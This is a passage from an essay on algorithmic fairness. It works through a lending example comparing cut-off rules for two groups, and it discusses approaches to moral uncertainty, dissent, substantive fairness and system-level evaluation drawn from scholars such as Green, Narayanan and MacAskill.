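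- When they optimise the system, they have to check that it meets its specification and that it works in practice. Rule 2 could pass every test on old data and still produce unequal error rates among new applicants.
- When the system is in use, people need to be able to leave it or to change it by objecting. An applicant with no other lender depends entirely on being heard.

Dobbe and colleagues want developers to provide channels for dissent at every stage, and to keep open the option of not building the system if dissent persists. That would have given Amsterdam's Participation Council more influence over Smart Check. But Dobbe and colleagues do not specify how much dissent should stop a project. Whichever rule the lender chooses will have opponents, and if the lender abandons the system, its loan officers will make the decisions, with their own error rates.

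### Deciding without a complete ranking

Suppose the panel has to choose by Friday and has added a middle rule. All three rules treat group B the same way. They wrongly refuse 5% of its reliable applicants, and 62.5% of the flags in that group are correct.

| Group A | Rule 1 | Middle rule | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable applicants refused | 90 of 800 (11%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
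| Future defaulters who get loans | 50 of 200 | 75 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 62.5% | 68% | 71% |

**People can agree on a rule without agreeing on a theory.** The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases where people back the same decision for different reasons, as judges often do. One panel member might support Rule 1 to protect families from debt, and another might support it to protect the owners' profits.

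Narayanan finds a similar practice in public administration. He draws on a 1959 paper by Charles Lindblom, who argued that officials judge a policy good when they agree on the policy itself, not when they agree that it serves a stated goal. Lindblom thought people could hardly know how they weigh values such as speed and accuracy until they chose between particular policies. Narayanan sees a difficulty in applying this to algorithms, because developers have to specify goals in advance. But the lender's software needs only a cut-off, so the panel can agree on one and still disagree about why it is right.

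A change in the facts could end such an agreement. If the lender bought insurance that cut its loss on each default to below €1,000, Rule 2 would become more profitable and the member who cares about profits would switch sides. If the panel splits evenly on the rules themselves, there is no agreement to use.

**Weighting the theories.** Others would treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed ways to weight how strongly each theory supports an option by how likely the theory is to be true. Suppose a panel member gives 60% credence to a theory under which Rule 1 is better by 10 points, and 40% to one under which Rule 2 is better by 30. Rule 2 wins by 12 points to 6, even though she thinks the theory supporting it is less likely to be true.

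However, the two theories do not share a unit. If the 30 points should be 10, Rule 1 wins by 6 to 4. The member could stipulate that the stakes are equal under both theories, but that is a further judgement about morality, and other members will have different credences. Dobbe and colleagues also object that this approach assumes one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. If the rules are on a par, no such calculation can represent the choice accurately.

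The panel could rule out any option that every plausible moral theory rejects. This would eliminate refusing everyone in A, and equalising error rates by refusing people in B at random. People can agree that both options are bad even if they dispute which theories are plausible.

Which rules remain acceptable depends on the test. The economist Amartya Sen would let people choose any option that is not worse than another, which leaves all three rules in the table. The philosopher Isaac Levi would require an option to be best in at least one relevant respect. He would exclude the middle rule, because Rule 1 is best for equal precision and Rule 2 is best for equal false positive rates. That seems too strict here, because the middle rule has a smaller gap in precision than Rule 2 and a smaller gap in false positive rates than Rule 1. Sen's test is more reasonable, but the panel would still need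 a vote or a lottery to choose among the three.

### Changing the options

All of these methods take the list of rules as given, which Green thinks is why the dilemma looks so intractable. Formal algorithmic fairness, as he calls it, examines a single decision in isolation. Even a perfectly accurate prediction of reoffending, which would satisfy both sides' metrics in the COMPAS dispute, would lead courts to detain a larger share of black defendants, because past and present discrimination has left them at higher risk.

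Green's alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, has three steps. Reformers first ask whether the differences between groups reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, they can use the ordinary metrics. Otherwise, they look for reforms that reduce the differences before the decision (the relational response) or the harm after it (the structural response). Finally, they ask whether an algorithm would help. For pretrial detention, his suggestions include better access to housing and education, support instead of jail for high-risk defendants, and software that speeds up the clearing of criminal records.

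If members of A default more often because of layoffs, the lender could let borrowers who lose their jobs pause their repayments. If this cut the number of future defaulters in A from 200 to 120 and left B unchanged, Rule 1 would wrongly refuse about 6% of A's reliable applicants instead of 11%. Another structural response would be to offer flagged applicants a smaller loan. If the lender increased the loan for those who repaid, it would also learn how many of the people it flags are reliable.

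These changes might do more for A than any choice between the rules, but someone has to pay for them, and the lender still needs a rule for deciding who gets only a small loan. Green accepts that his approach does not remove all normative conflict. People will disagree about which inequalities are unjust, and he wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant voice in deciding which ones are. He also acknowledges that justice can conflict with other values, such as liberty.

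### Is the algorithm the right thing to judge?

Narayanan calls algorithmic fairness a category error because he thinks fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system, including the organisation, its staff and its appeals process, and not of the algorithm alone. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for defendants, white defendants benefited more than black defendants, mainly because judges in largely white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Testing the scores alone would not have revealed this disparity.

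A focus on gaps between groups can also distract from more basic questions, such as whether it would be just to jail people for crimes they have not yet committed, even if COMPAS had equal error rates, and whether hiring tools work at all. Narayanan cites journalists who found that one video-interview tool scored an applicant much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. He argues that correcting such a tool's bias is "a bandage for a bandage" if employers use the tool to avoid fixing a broken hiring process.

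He would therefore ask the lender whether its score predicts default, whether applicants can get an explanation and correct errors, and what loan officers do with the flags. He would also welcome evidence on how people compare very different harms. In one study he describes, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify anyone dangerous enough to justify it. The lender could ask applicants whether they would rather be wrongly refused or receive a loan they could not repay. If most feared default far more, that would support Rule 1, though it would not show how to divide the risks between A and B.

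Like Hellman, Narayanan treats a gap in error rates as a possible sign of discrimination, but he objects to requiring systems to have equal rates.

Narayanan would leave the remaining value judgements to democratic politics, in which he includes public debate. A 2016 investigation found that white residents of US cities were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Scholars can devise a metric to support almost any view of how far the company should make up for past injustice, but Narayanan thinks the public will resist one it finds unacceptable, however good the philosophical argument. He wants scholars to try to change public opinion instead of bypassing it.

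That is sound advice for making a reform last, but public acceptance doesn't make it fair. If B's members outvote A's over Rule 2, as in the lending cooperative, they still haven't shown A's reliable applicants that Rule 1 is fair.
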